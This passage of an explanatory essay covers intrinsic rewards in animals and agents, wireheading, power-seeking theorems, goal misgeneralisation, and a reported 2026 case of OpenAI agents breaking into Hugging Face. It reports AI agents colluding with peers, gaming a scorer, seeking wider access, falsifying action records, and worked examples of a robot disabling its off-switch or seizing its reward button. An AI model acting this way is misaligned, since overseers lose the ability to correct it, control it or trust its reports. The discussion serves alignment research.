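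An inborn habit of walking into new places could explain some of this without any reward, but it can't explain the monkeys' bar pressing. No monkey is born with a habit of pressing bars to open windows, so the view must have worked as a reward that taught them to press. Singh and colleagues note that experimenters could also strengthen other behaviour by offering the opportunity to explore.

Hull's supporters could still say that the view was a secondary reward. Most psychologists came to reject this for two reasons. The first is the one that Barto and colleagues give, that children explore very soon after birth. The second is that secondary rewards fade. Suppose an animal values a bell at 0.9 because food has always followed it, and the food stops. With the Q-learning rule and $\alpha = 0.5$, every bell without food halves the estimate:

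$$0.9 \rightarrow 0.45 \rightarrow 0.225 \rightarrow 0.11 \rightarrow \dots$$

After ten bells it is below 0.001. In experiments, animals still sought the chance to explore when it no longer led to food or anything else they needed.

The second reason is stronger, since a newborn does get fed and comforted many times in its first weeks. Together the two reasons make a good case that evolution built some kind of curiosity into mammals as a reward in its own right, but they don't show which kind. A monkey that opens a latch sees something new, learns how the latch works and gains control over it, so Harlow's puzzle experiments are consistent with almost every intrinsic reward that computer scientists have proposed.

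### Which drive fits a fruit fly?

One way to tell the candidates apart is to train simulated animals on each and see which behaves most like the real animal. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) did this with fruit flies in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*. An earlier team had recorded brain activity in nine flies while each walked on a floating ball for 30 minutes, in darkness and with its head fixed in place. The flies had no task, but they kept turning left and right. Activity in one brain region weakly predicted the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds before it happened.

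Kutscher and colleagues had 20 agents, each with a different intrinsic reward, each control a realistic simulated fly body. Every tenth of a second, an agent chose to walk forward, turn gently or sharply to either side, stop, or groom. Each agent made 50 million choices in a world with obstacles and smells, learning from its intrinsic reward alone. The researchers then stopped the learning, placed the agent on a simulated ball where it could not see or smell, and ran nine half-hour sessions. They also trained an agent with a task reward for finding the source of a smell.

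| | Left turns | Right turns | Turn predicted from internal activity | Turn predicted from movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 1,362 | 2,424 | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| Diversity Is All You Need | 894 | 785 | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up (novelty) | 76 | 121 | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| Empowerment | 63 | 4,850 | 50.0% | 50.8% |
| Random network distillation | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Task reward (find the smell) | 0 | 10,541 | – | – |

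The predictions use only what happened 8 to 15 seconds before the turn, and guessing would score 50%. Nine of the 20 intrinsically motivated agents never turned or turned only one way.

The best match came from Diversity Is All You Need, a skill-discovery method that gives an agent a random label and rewards it for behaving in a way that reveals the label. Each label produced its own habit, so the agent turned mostly left in some of the nine sessions and mostly right in others. Real flies differ in the same way. One made 140 left turns and 2 right turns, and another made 27 left and 543 right. An untrained agent that also received labels showed a much narrower spread, so training contributed to the variation. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that a fly's small brain can hold only one exploration strategy, and that evolution favours a population whose members explore differently.

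This result is interesting, but it is weak evidence about flies' built-in drives. The researchers trained each agent only once. The skill-discovery agent's turns were much easier to predict than a real fly's, and its joint positions and other body signals alone predicted them 79.1% of the time, so most of the apparent foresight may come from posture. The earlier team attributed part of the flies' bias toward one side to how each fly was mounted on the ball. A fly could also favor one side because of how its brain grew, without any reward for being different from other flies.

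The task-reward agent is also a weak comparison, because it had learned to follow a smell that the test removed. The study therefore compares drives with one another and shows very little about whether flies need one.

### Children and the star machines

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors think that a drive for control explains much of how children learn about causes. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice and prefer control. In the first study, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines that turned one star into another. Each machine had a big, a medium and a small slot. The first machine always produced the same size of star, whichever slot was used. The second produced a star whose size matched the slot's. The third produced sizes at random.

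Empowerment measures how much control the user has over the result, not how much the result varies. The first machine gives its user no influence over the result, so its empowerment is 0 bits. The second lets the user choose among three results, so its empowerment is $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. The random machine's results vary, but its empowerment is also 0 because the user can't control them.

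The participants then had to make new things, such as an extra small star with a newly added slot. Adults picked the right slot 81% of the time and children 46%, compared with 33% for guessing among the machines. When asked which machine they would keep for work, to make new things, 75% of adults and 49% of children chose the controllable, varied one. In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, each machine controlled either the size or the brightness of its stars while the other feature varied at random. About 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the size machine to make things bigger, and about 71% of children and 88% of adults chose the brightness machine to make things brighter.

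So even children can tell what they control from what merely varies. That isn't yet evidence of a drive, because the tasks required them to make particular stars, and a child asked for a small star needed a machine that made small stars on request. An agent with only a task reward would choose the same way.

When Yiu and colleagues asked which machine participants would keep to play with, 59% of adults still chose the controllable, varied machine, but the children split almost evenly among the three. Both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work. The researchers suggest that children may be especially sensitive to information gain, or that their answers were just noisier. But a child who understands that a machine is random has little left to learn from it, so choosing it looks more like a taste for surprise, unless the child still hopes to find a pattern.

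Older studies of babies provide better evidence that control is rewarding in itself. In the 1970s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a crib mobile to the foot of babies as young as three months, and the babies learned to kick to make the mobile move. In similar studies, babies kept turning their heads to switch on a pattern of lights even after they had stopped looking at it, except for a quick glance to check that it had come on. They smiled and cooed when their own action caused the effect, but not when the same effect happened regardless of what they did. If the lights had been the reward, the babies should have reacted the same way in both cases.

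### Trivial or false?

If animals have several built-in rewards, does that refute "Reward is enough"? In *Reward Is Not Enough* (not Glukhov's later essay of the same title), Byrnes (2021) objects that Silver and colleagues don't separate evolution from learning within a lifetime in their biological examples. He thinks their hypothesis is trivial on one reading and mostly false on the other.

If evolution is the reward maximiser and reproductive success is the reward, then reward was enough to produce perception and language, since humans have both. But if the reward is the signal an animal learns from during its life, which in brains involves the chemical dopamine, Byrnes thinks reward isn't enough, because much of what a brain does isn't learned from one reward signal. Some parts learn by prediction, some have their own reward signals, and some are wired from birth.

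The existence of humans shows that selection for offspring can lead to language in at least one lineage, so "trivial" is slightly too dismissive. Silver and colleagues make the much larger claim that maximizing any of a great many rewards in a rich environment requires such abilities. Plants are a reason to doubt that, and Byrnes is right that human evolution can't settle it.

On the other reading, his case rests largely on two examples.

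### Why a young bird needs two signals

Byrnes asks the reader to design the brain of a songbird that learns from rewards. An inborn circuit already scores how good the bird's song sounds, from 0 to 1, and that score is the obvious reward for singing. But the bird also has to choose between practising and looking for food, and the worse it sings, the more it needs to practise.

Suppose an hour of foraging gives a young bird a reward of 0.5, and its song scores 0.1. If the reward for practice equals the score, the bird forages instead and never learns to sing. If the reward is 1 minus the score, or 0.9, the bird practises, but worse singing now brings more reward, so it learns to sing badly.

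Rewarding improvement doesn't help a slow learner. This reward resembles potential-based shaping, with the song's quality as the potential, so a bird's total reward can't exceed its total improvement. A bird that takes 1,000 sessions to raise its song's quality from 0.1 to 1 averages a reward of 0.0009 per session. Byrnes considers an innate desire, "I want to be able to sing well," instead, but he doubts that most birds can have such a complicated thought, or that genes could pick it out in a brain that did.

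His solution gives different parts of the brain different reward signals. The part that controls the notes gets more reward for a better song, and the part that decides how to spend the morning gets more reward for practice while the song is bad. In the example, the bird practises until its song scores 0.5 and then starts to prefer foraging.

Byrnes believes that evolution arrived at this arrangement, citing a 2011 paper by the neuroscientists Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg. An article in the magazine Asterisk, by a neuroscientist who supports Byrnes's ideas, describes recordings that fit the first half of the arrangement. Young birds memorise the song of an older tutor. When they practise, some dopamine neurons respond to whether a note was closer to the tutor's song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal. The recordings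 support a special signal for the notes, but they don't bear on whether bad singers find practice more rewarding.

A defender of a single reward could correctly point out that a bird with enough foresight would practise now to attract a mate next year, so birdsong does not challenge the claim about the best policy. But a young bird has never attracted a mate, so its value function has had no chance to learn that practice helps attract one. Birdsong is therefore another example of a bounded learner that does better with a reward other than its task.

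### What if reward trained the eyes?

Byrnes's other example is about perception. A camper wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. Suppose his whole brain then changes to make that bad experience less likely. He would become less keen on camping, which is sensible, but he would also become less inclined to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system would become less likely to classify a dark moving shape as a spider. Byrnes calls this wishful thinking, and argues that low-level perception in brains avoids it by learning from prediction, with no direct role for reward.

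The problem depends on where the reward comes from. Game-playing programs often use the score to train their vision, but they don't learn to see imaginary points, because the score comes from the game and misreading the screen doesn't raise it. An animal's brain computes every reward itself, partly from what its senses report, so a brain that could change those reports to feel better might well do so. Byrnes thinks this also explains why the brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the main rewards, do little or no learning. If they learned to maximise a signal they also calculated, they could just turn it up.

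Byrnes applies the lesson to AI as well. If a single reward trains a system both to design a solar panel and to report to its owner, the system may learn to choose words that advance the design, including misleading ones. He wants the part that chooses words to have its own reward, for clear and honest communication. He accepts that parts with different rewards may start to trick one another, as when his brainstem stops him from crossing a narrow footbridge he knows is safe.

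Silver and colleagues answer some of this by saying that an agent can learn from everything it observes, and their footnote allows an internal reward that differs from the goal. Byrnes anticipates that they might call a brain with many signals a more sophisticated kind of reinforcement learner. He doesn't object to that, but says the paper and its title gave him a different impression. His examples count against the conjecture that one reward signal, given to the whole system, will produce those abilities, but they don't refute the claim that abilities serve reward, since perception that learns by prediction can still exist for that reason.

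### A teacher inside the brain

Byrnes has since built these ideas into a theory of the whole brain, which Asterisk summarises. He divides the brain into two systems. The *learning subsystem*, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed at birth. It produces reflexes and the signals that train the learning subsystem, and it processes some sensory input itself. The superior colliculus, for example, detects movement, threats and faces before the cortex has learned what a face is.

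A scientist can feel ashamed after a mistake in front of a colleague she admires, even though no gene can contain the idea of a scientific colleague. To explain this, Byrnes proposes that some circuits, which he calls *Thought Assessors*, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. For example, a baby laughs when something seems slightly dangerous but basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. A circuit that learns to predict the laugh from the baby's growing store of concepts can later respond to a joke. Each Thought Assessor is a small value function, and Byrnes expects there to be hundreds or thousands of them, each trained on its own inborn signal.

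There is evidence for the division, but it is indirect. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect evolution to have put detailed instructions. But those regions also control breathing, temperature and sleep, which could need many cell types whether or not the regions teach the cortex anything. Fruit flies offer a more specific parallel. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the brain area where flies learn associations, and this is hard to reconcile with one reward signal for everything. *Asterisk* itself calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details".

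Byrnes's most disputed claim is probably that the learning subsystem starts out nearly blank. Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist, holds that babies are born with "core knowledge" that constrains what they can conclude about the world. Gopnik and her co-authors see a drawback in relying on such knowledge, because children also learn things that no ancestor could have known, such as how a television remote works. Byrnes could place some inborn knowledge in the steering subsystem, where simple detectors could help train the learning subsystem. A 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman learned to recognise hands this way, starting from a built-in cue for one thing making another move.

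Other researchers doubt that animals choose actions by learning from reward at all. Byrnes calls this view reasonable but mistaken. Many AI researchers doubt that any of this matters for machines, because they expect large language models to become generally intelligent without a brain-like design.

### How selection for offspring produced a sweet tooth

Natural selection favors animals that leave more descendants, yet squirrels want nuts and, as far as anyone can tell, don't care about descendants. The outer process that Singh and colleagues describe explains why. A squirrel that learned only from its number of offspring would get its first useful signal after it had already found food, avoided hawks and attracted a mate. Most would die before learning anything. A squirrel that gets a reward from every nut can learn from thousands of rewards in its first year.

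If some squirrels find nuts slightly more rewarding than others do because of a chance genetic difference, they eat better, more of their young survive, and the next generation contains more squirrels with that taste. This process doesn't require squirrels to know what their rewards are for. It also favours a reward for mating, and one for exploring new places wherever exploring tends to lead to food or escape routes.

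The squirrel therefore wants nuts for their own sake, and such wants can persist after they stop being useful. Animals eagerly eat food that meets no bodily need, and animals that lack nothing will work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain. People enjoy sex no less when they use contraception. Natural selection has had little time to respond to contraception, and meanwhile the sex drive persists without the reproduction that caused it to evolve.

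### Is training a machine like evolution?

Some AI safety researchers treat this history as a warning. Evolution selected for reproductive success over an enormous number of generations, yet it produced creatures that want other things. Training an AI on one reward might likewise produce a system that wants something else, and nobody would notice until its circumstances changed, as ours did when contraception became available.

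The analogy between natural selection and training holds in part. Both keep whatever has scored well so far, and neither can favour an agent that wants the right thing over one that merely behaves as if it did. An agent could therefore score well without wanting the right thing.

Critics reply that natural selection and training change different things. Selection changes genes, which specify a body, a learning method and a set of rewards. It gets roughly one result per life, and an animal's brain never receives a signal of its reproductive success. Training adjusts the network that chooses the actions, often after each batch of experience. We can therefore infer little from squirrels' not wanting descendants about what a robot will want after its network has learned from millions of rewards for clean plates.

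These critics think learning within a human lifetime is the better comparison, since a child's brain, like a trained network, changes gradually in response to reward and prediction. The comparison doesn't remove the worry, because people don't simply end up wanting their own reward signals. Someone may refuse a drug she knows would feel wonderful, or care about what happens after her death. The critics agree that this is a mismatch too, but they draw some hope from it, because learning from inborn rewards is also the only process known to have produced human values. Billions of people have gone through it, but they share much the same reward system, so it is closer to one experiment repeated many times than to billions of different ones.

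Byrnes also expects that advanced AI will resemble an animal learning during its life more than it resembles evolution. On that view, the engineer who adjusts the reward between training runs plays the role of evolution. The biological record here favours built-in drives, since selection produced curiosity in animals as different as rats and humans. But selection had to work with animals that start learning anew in each generation. A young squirrel inherits reflexes and drives but not its mother's memory of the wood, while an engineer can copy everything one robot has learned into the next.

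## Does training on task reward alone turn means into ends?

An engineer who has read about the sweet tooth might leave drives out altogether. Suppose a kitchen robot is trained only on a reward of 1 for each clean plate. It still has to learn to open cupboards, recharge its battery and perhaps keep away from people who might unplug it. Its reward doesn't cover knowledge, power or survival, so one might expect it to seek them only while they help it clean plates.

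Some researchers expect a robot rewarded only for clean plates to end up pursuing the reward signal itself. Others expect it to pursue clean plates and treat knowledge and power as means. Still others think training only strengthens whatever behaviour came before reward, so a habit that began as a means can persist after it stops being useful.

### An agent that wants its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an advanced agent that has to work out what its reward depends on. Suppose the agent is a robot whose owner presses a button to send the reward whenever she finds a clean plate. After a thousand plates, the robot's records fit two explanations equally well: clean plates bring reward, or button presses do. Cohen and colleagues think the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward is what counts, and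 note that "no observation can refute that".

The two explanations make different predictions only when something other than a clean plate leads to a press. A robot that plans to maximise reward has a good reason to find out what happens then. Suppose washing up earns it 100 a day, and it sees a 1% chance that pressing the button itself would earn 5,000 a day. Trying this for one day changes its expected reward for the year by

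$$0.01 \times (5{,}000 - 100) \times 365 \;-\; 0.99 \times 100 \;\approx\; 17{,}800$$

so it tries, even though it thinks the attempt will almost certainly fail. If pressing works, the robot has no further use for plates. Researchers call this *wireheading*. The robot would also have a reason to stop its owner from taking the button away, so it would seek control over her as a means to reward. Cohen and Hutter, summarising the argument for The Decoder, conclude that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

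One remedy Cohen and colleagues discuss is *myopia*, which means making the agent care only about the near future. A robot that counts only today's reward compares 100 for washing up with $0.01 \times 5{,}000 = 50$ for the button, and washes up. But it would also never spend a day rearranging the cupboards to save time for the rest of the year. They have concerns about this and the other remedies they consider, such as training the agent to imitate people.

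The argument is convincing for an agent that forms explanations of its reward and plans to maximize it, but it doesn't show that training a neural network on rewards produces such an agent.

### What reward does to a network

Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that training on task reward alone usually doesn't turn means into ends. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, an online essay from 2022, he calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably skip the task to get reward rather than do the task without reward. A dishwashing robot of this kind would rather press its reward button and leave the dishes dirty than wash them with the button unplugged. Turner doesn't expect reward to be the main motive of agents trained by reinforcement learning.

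His reason is what the learning algorithm does with a reward. He has in mind *policy-gradient* methods, which make the actions that preceded a reward more likely in similar situations. In the simplest version, the learner gives each action $b$ a score $\theta_b$ and turns the scores into probabilities $\pi(b)$. After taking action $a$ and receiving reward $r$, it changes every score:

$$\theta_b \leftarrow \theta_b + \alpha\, r\,\big(\mathbb{1}[b = a] - \pi(b)\big)$$

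The term $\mathbb{1}[b=a]$ is 1 for the action the robot took and 0 for the others. Suppose the robot is equally likely to wash a plate or press the button, and it washes a plate. With $\alpha = 1$ and a reward of 1, the score for washing rises from 0 to 0.5 and the score for pressing falls to −0.5. The probability of washing rises to 0.73, and to 0.82 after a second plate. The robot has become less likely to press the button, although pressing would have earned far more reward, because the algorithm can reinforce only actions the robot has taken.

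If the robot had pressed the button first, the same update would have made it press it more often. Turner therefore advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it does. By then, he thinks, the agent will have learned to care about something like clean plates. It can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press again and leave the plates dirty, so it has a reason not to start. People who avoid a drug for fear of becoming addicted reason the same way.

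Turner rejects the objection that training must favour agents that seek reward because it keeps whatever gets the most reward. He argues that training favours seeking anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly. If the target in a game is the only red object, agents that seek reward, the target or red things all score the same. The objection would also imply that evolution produced animals that want descendants, which it didn't.

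Another objection is that some learning methods provably converge on the policy with the highest reward. But the proofs require the agent to keep updating its estimates for every situation, including ones it would do better to avoid. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would become addicted to any drug that was rewarding enough. A robot that tried everything would soon break itself, so nobody trains robots that way in the real world.

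Turner limits his claim. He later added a note that the essay covers model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't plan with a model of the world. He expects intelligent agents to care about reward a little, as many people seem to. He also allows that if an agent already thinks "this will be rewarding" when it acts, training will strengthen that thought. He says he hasn't analysed agents that start from a pretrained language model. That gap matters a good deal now, because such a model has learned about scores, graders and rewards from text before its reinforcement learning begins.

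Cohen et al. and Turner are therefore partly describing different agents. The button argument applies to a network that comes to plan towards whatever its reward depends on, but much more weakly to one that has only acquired routines and goals that used to bring reward.

### Power as a means to clean plates

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) expects any sufficiently advanced AI system to seek certain means to its goals, such as survival, unless its designers explicitly counteract this. He calls these means "drives", although nobody builds them in. Even a robot that cares only about clean plates could therefore cause trouble. Bostrom calls his version of the claim the instrumental convergence thesis.

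Survival is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose the robot washes one plate per step, the discount factor is 0.9, and after each step there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off for good. Its expected total $V$ satisfies

$$V = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times V$$

which gives about 5.3. The robot could instead spend one step disabling the switch. It would earn nothing in that step, and if it was still running afterwards it could expect 10, the value of washing plates forever. That plan is worth $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$, so the robot disables the switch.

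This reward doesn't include survival, and the robot stops disabling the switch when doing so is no longer worth more than washing up. With a discount factor of 0.4, washing up is worth 1.6 and disabling the switch 0.6. If the robot learns that nobody ever uses the switch, then even with a discount factor of 0.9, washing up is worth 10 and disabling the switch 9. The robot leaves the switch alone in both cases, as we would expect if survival is only a means.

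Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove that something like this holds for most goals. They define the power of a state $s$ as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest total reward the agent could get starting from $s$ if its reward function were $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for being in $s$ now, which the agent can't change, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot in the "off" state has to stay there, so its power is 0.5. A robot that can settle in the better of two rooms has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With three rooms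 to choose from, its power is 3/4.

Empowerment also rises with the number of options, but Turner and colleagues ask whether an agent will seek options without being rewarded for doing so.

Their main theorem depends on counting. Suppose the robot can end up switched off or settled in one of three rooms, and these four states have four different rewards. "Off" has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 ways to assign the rewards to the states. In the other 18, a robot that maximizes its long-run average reward does best by staying on. With 99 rooms, "off" would be best in 1 case out of 100.

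The theorem extends this to any set of states where the agent could end up. It considers every version of a reward function that can be made by swapping rewards between states. If one set of end states contains a copy of another, at least as many versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one, provided that the two sets don't overlap with the remaining options. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who walks into a ghost can only stay in the "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. For most rewards, including ones unlike the usual score, the best player therefore avoids the ghost.

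### How much the theorem predicts

Turner and colleagues prove this for optimal policies in a world with a finite number of states, where the agent can see the full state. The result about end states also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over an endless future. An agent that cares only about the next step has no general reason to avoid dying, because the "game over" state is as likely as any other to have the higher reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in most real tasks the agent can't see the whole world and that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the requirement of an optimal policy and covers any decision-maker whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes.

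A bigger difficulty is that "most" counts every version of a reward equally. In the example, settling in the kitchen is also best in only 6 of the 24 cases, but a designer who wants clean plates will choose one of those 6 on purpose. Turner and colleagues accept that some versions may be likelier than others in practice. For shutdown, however, the rewards designers usually choose also favor staying on, because a robot earns nothing when it is off and something when it washes plates. The exceptions are rewards that penalize running. If the kitchen will never get dirty again and each step subtracts 0.01 for electricity, the robot does better to switch itself off.

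Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many final goals, but doubts that it helps much in predicting what an agent will do. Without knowing an agent's goals, one often can't say which of its options gives it more power. For example, a robot might have to choose between a faster arm and keys to the neighbours' flats, and either could give it more power, depending on its goals. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because the option that gives more power is then easier to identify.

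Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the step from these theorems to the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. He argues that this fear depends on a strong version of instrumental convergence, which neither the informal arguments nor Turner's theorem establishes. The robot above had a reason to disable one switch when that meant giving up one plate. This falls far short of a reason to take over the house, where it would have to give up more, take greater risks and face more resistance. Turner and colleagues also say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking would take power away from others.

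The claim that agents will protect their present goals has critics. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to work out what an agent with random desires would tend to choose. He found a bias towards keeping those desires, as Bostrom expected, and another towards choices that leave less to chance. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. A robot that has stopped caring about plates isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. But a robot that still cared about next year's plates would have a reason to prevent the change, so the case for preserving goals depends largely on how far ahead they reach.

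Turner has since said in an online discussion that he thinks his theorems are informative about an agent's internal goals, not about the best policy for its reward. If he is right, we need to know which goals training produces before we can apply the theorems.

### How a key gets its value

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described one way training can give an agent the wrong goal. Training searches through possible programs for one that scores well on an objective. If the program it selects also plans towards a goal, they call it a *mesa-optimiser*, and its goal may differ from the training objective. A *proxy* is a goal that is only correlated with the objective.

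In *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, Byrnes (2020) suggests the same mismatch can arise in a machine built like his picture of the brain, in which a reward signal steers a system that learns and plans. The system looks for what accompanies the reward and makes that its goal. Byrnes compares this to trying a new food that tastes amazing. You now have the goal of eating it again, and may plan cleverly to get it, for example by shopping somewhere else. A means could become an end in this way, without any built-in reward for it, if the system notices that the means accompanies reward.

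A means can also outlast its use in a simpler way, which needs no planner. Suppose picking up a key lets the robot open a chest one step later, and the chest gives a reward of 1. The key gives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot learns that picking up a key is worth 0.9. Now remove the chests and let the robot keep learning with $\alpha = 0.1$. Each useless key then lowers the estimate by a tenth, much as each bell without food lowered the animal's estimate by half:

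$$V_n = 0.9 \times (1 - 0.1)^n, \qquad V_{10} = 0.9^{11} \approx 0.31$$

If learning stops before the chests disappear, the estimate stays at 0.9 however many useless keys the robot picks up.

Even if the robot keeps learning, the value it learned for keys may never disappear completely. Suppose it could wash a plate worth 0.4 instead of collecting a key. It keeps collecting keys until the eighth one lowers their value to 0.387, then switches to plates. It now gets no more evidence about keys, so their value stays at 0.387. When the plates run out, it goes back to collecting keys.

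One can test why an agent collects keys in the same way as why a robot opens cupboards, by removing the payoff and watching. Three kinds of agent would all collect keys while there were chests, but would behave differently once the chests were gone:

| Why the agent collects keys | Chests removed, learning on | Chests removed, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| It plans to open chests | Stops when it sees there are no chests | Stops when it sees there are no chests |
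| It has a stored value for keys | Slows down as the value fades | Keeps collecting |
| Keys have become its goal | Keeps collecting, unless training wears the goal away | Keeps collecting |

When learning is turned off, a habit and an end look the same in this test. Putting the keys behind a kind of obstacle the agent has never met can help to separate them, provided the agent knows enough about the obstacle to plan a way around it. An agent with keys as its goal has a reason to work out the new route, while an agent with a stored value for familiar moves has nothing to guide it past the obstacle. The test works only if the agent can tell that the chests are gone.

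### Keys, chests and coins

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran something close to this experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent stays competent in new conditions but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something else. This differs from losing the ability, as when a robot drops plates in an unfamiliar kitchen.

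In the Keys and Chests game, the agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest. It gets a reward for opening a chest but not for picking up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. After training ended, the researchers tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where at most half of the keys could help.

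The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying. The detours reduced its discounted reward because it discounted the future at 0.999 per step. A 100-step detour reduces the value of the last chest to $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, of what it would have been without the detour. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it opened chests, so keys gave it more frequent signs of progress.

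Their other main experiment used CoinRun, a game in which the player runs from left to right past obstacles and enemies. The only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent mostly ignored it and ran competently to the end.

The agent wasn't completely indifferent to the coin, though. By the researchers' calculation, it missed the coin less often than a player who couldn't see it would. When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent went for the coin far more often, and raising that percentage helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins placed anywhere.

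It isn't clear what end the CoinRun agent pursued, because its critic, which estimated value, and its actor, which chose actions, disagreed. The critic gave its highest values to scenes beside the end wall, and across 950 test images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall passable. An agent that pursued what its critic valued would have stayed at the wall or come back to it, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, the actor kept going right. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to pursue or value the coin.

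Langosco and colleagues also tested a way to decide when behaviour counts as pursuing a goal. They compare how probable the behaviour is if the agent is heading for some destination with how probable it is if the agent only reacts in fixed ways to what is in front of it. On a small grid, paths that led reliably to the goal's old position were millions of times more probable if the agent was heading for a destination. But they wrote those paths themselves to illustrate the definition, so this doesn't show that the CoinRun or Keys and Chests agents were planning.

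The researchers say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and that other objectives might also explain what the agents did. The agents had no memory of earlier frames and didn't learn during the tests, so they couldn't notice over the course of a game that their spare keys were useless. A stored value for keys is therefore enough to explain the result, even if keys weren't an end for the agents. The researchers didn't continue training the same agents in the mazes with few chests, which would have shown how quickly the habit faded.

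An agent can easily learn to value a means as an end if both goals lead to nearly the same behavior in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the true goal, which rewards only chests, with a proxy that also rewards keys. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, both goals lead an agent to collect the 3 keys and open 3 chests, though the proxy may make it collect keys a little too early. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent needs only 3 keys, but one that values keys in themselves goes after every key it can reach. Task reward can correct that agent only if some of its training mazes have more keys than chests.

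Another approach is to let the agent discover that two explanations that fitted its training no longer agree. In *CoinRun* (2023), researchers let an agent keep learning, without reward information, in levels where the coin had moved, and report that it correctly generalised to the coin. The agent didn't settle for the first explanation that fitted its training, and an agent faced with Cohen and colleagues' button would need to do the same.

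### What moved OpenAI's agents

The payoff test is fairer for language models than for these game-playing agents, because a language model can read that the chests are gone and change its plan even though its weights stay fixed.

The best-documented case comes from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on a cybersecurity evaluation cooperated to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, read the agents' written reasoning to find out why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

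Most of the agents that started the attack on Hugging Face had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. They wanted the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and they seem to have attacked more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers. Many agents that joined later recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but said they took part because the research would be useful to the whole group and because they were inclined to help their "peers".

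Cohen and colleagues could point out that these agents pursued the score after they had given up on the task, which fits Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. But some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that. Training may have given these agents a broader goal, such as helping whoever asks, or a habit of persisting and cooperating that they applied where it didn't belong.

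Instrumental convergence also fits much of what happened. In a September 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cotra said the agents worked hard to get better internet access because they saw it as "a generic capability" that might help the group. She thought they sought capabilities, knowledge and freedom of action more broadly than earlier systems that had cheated on tests. That is close to what Omohundro predicted in 2008, and the agents pursued access as a means to something else, at least by their own account.

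Their account may be incomplete. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what produced its behaviour, and in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had successfully falsified small parts of the record of their actions. The investigators also studied the roughly 1,200 agents that had found one another, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so agents that gave up on an impossible task are mostly missing from the evidence.

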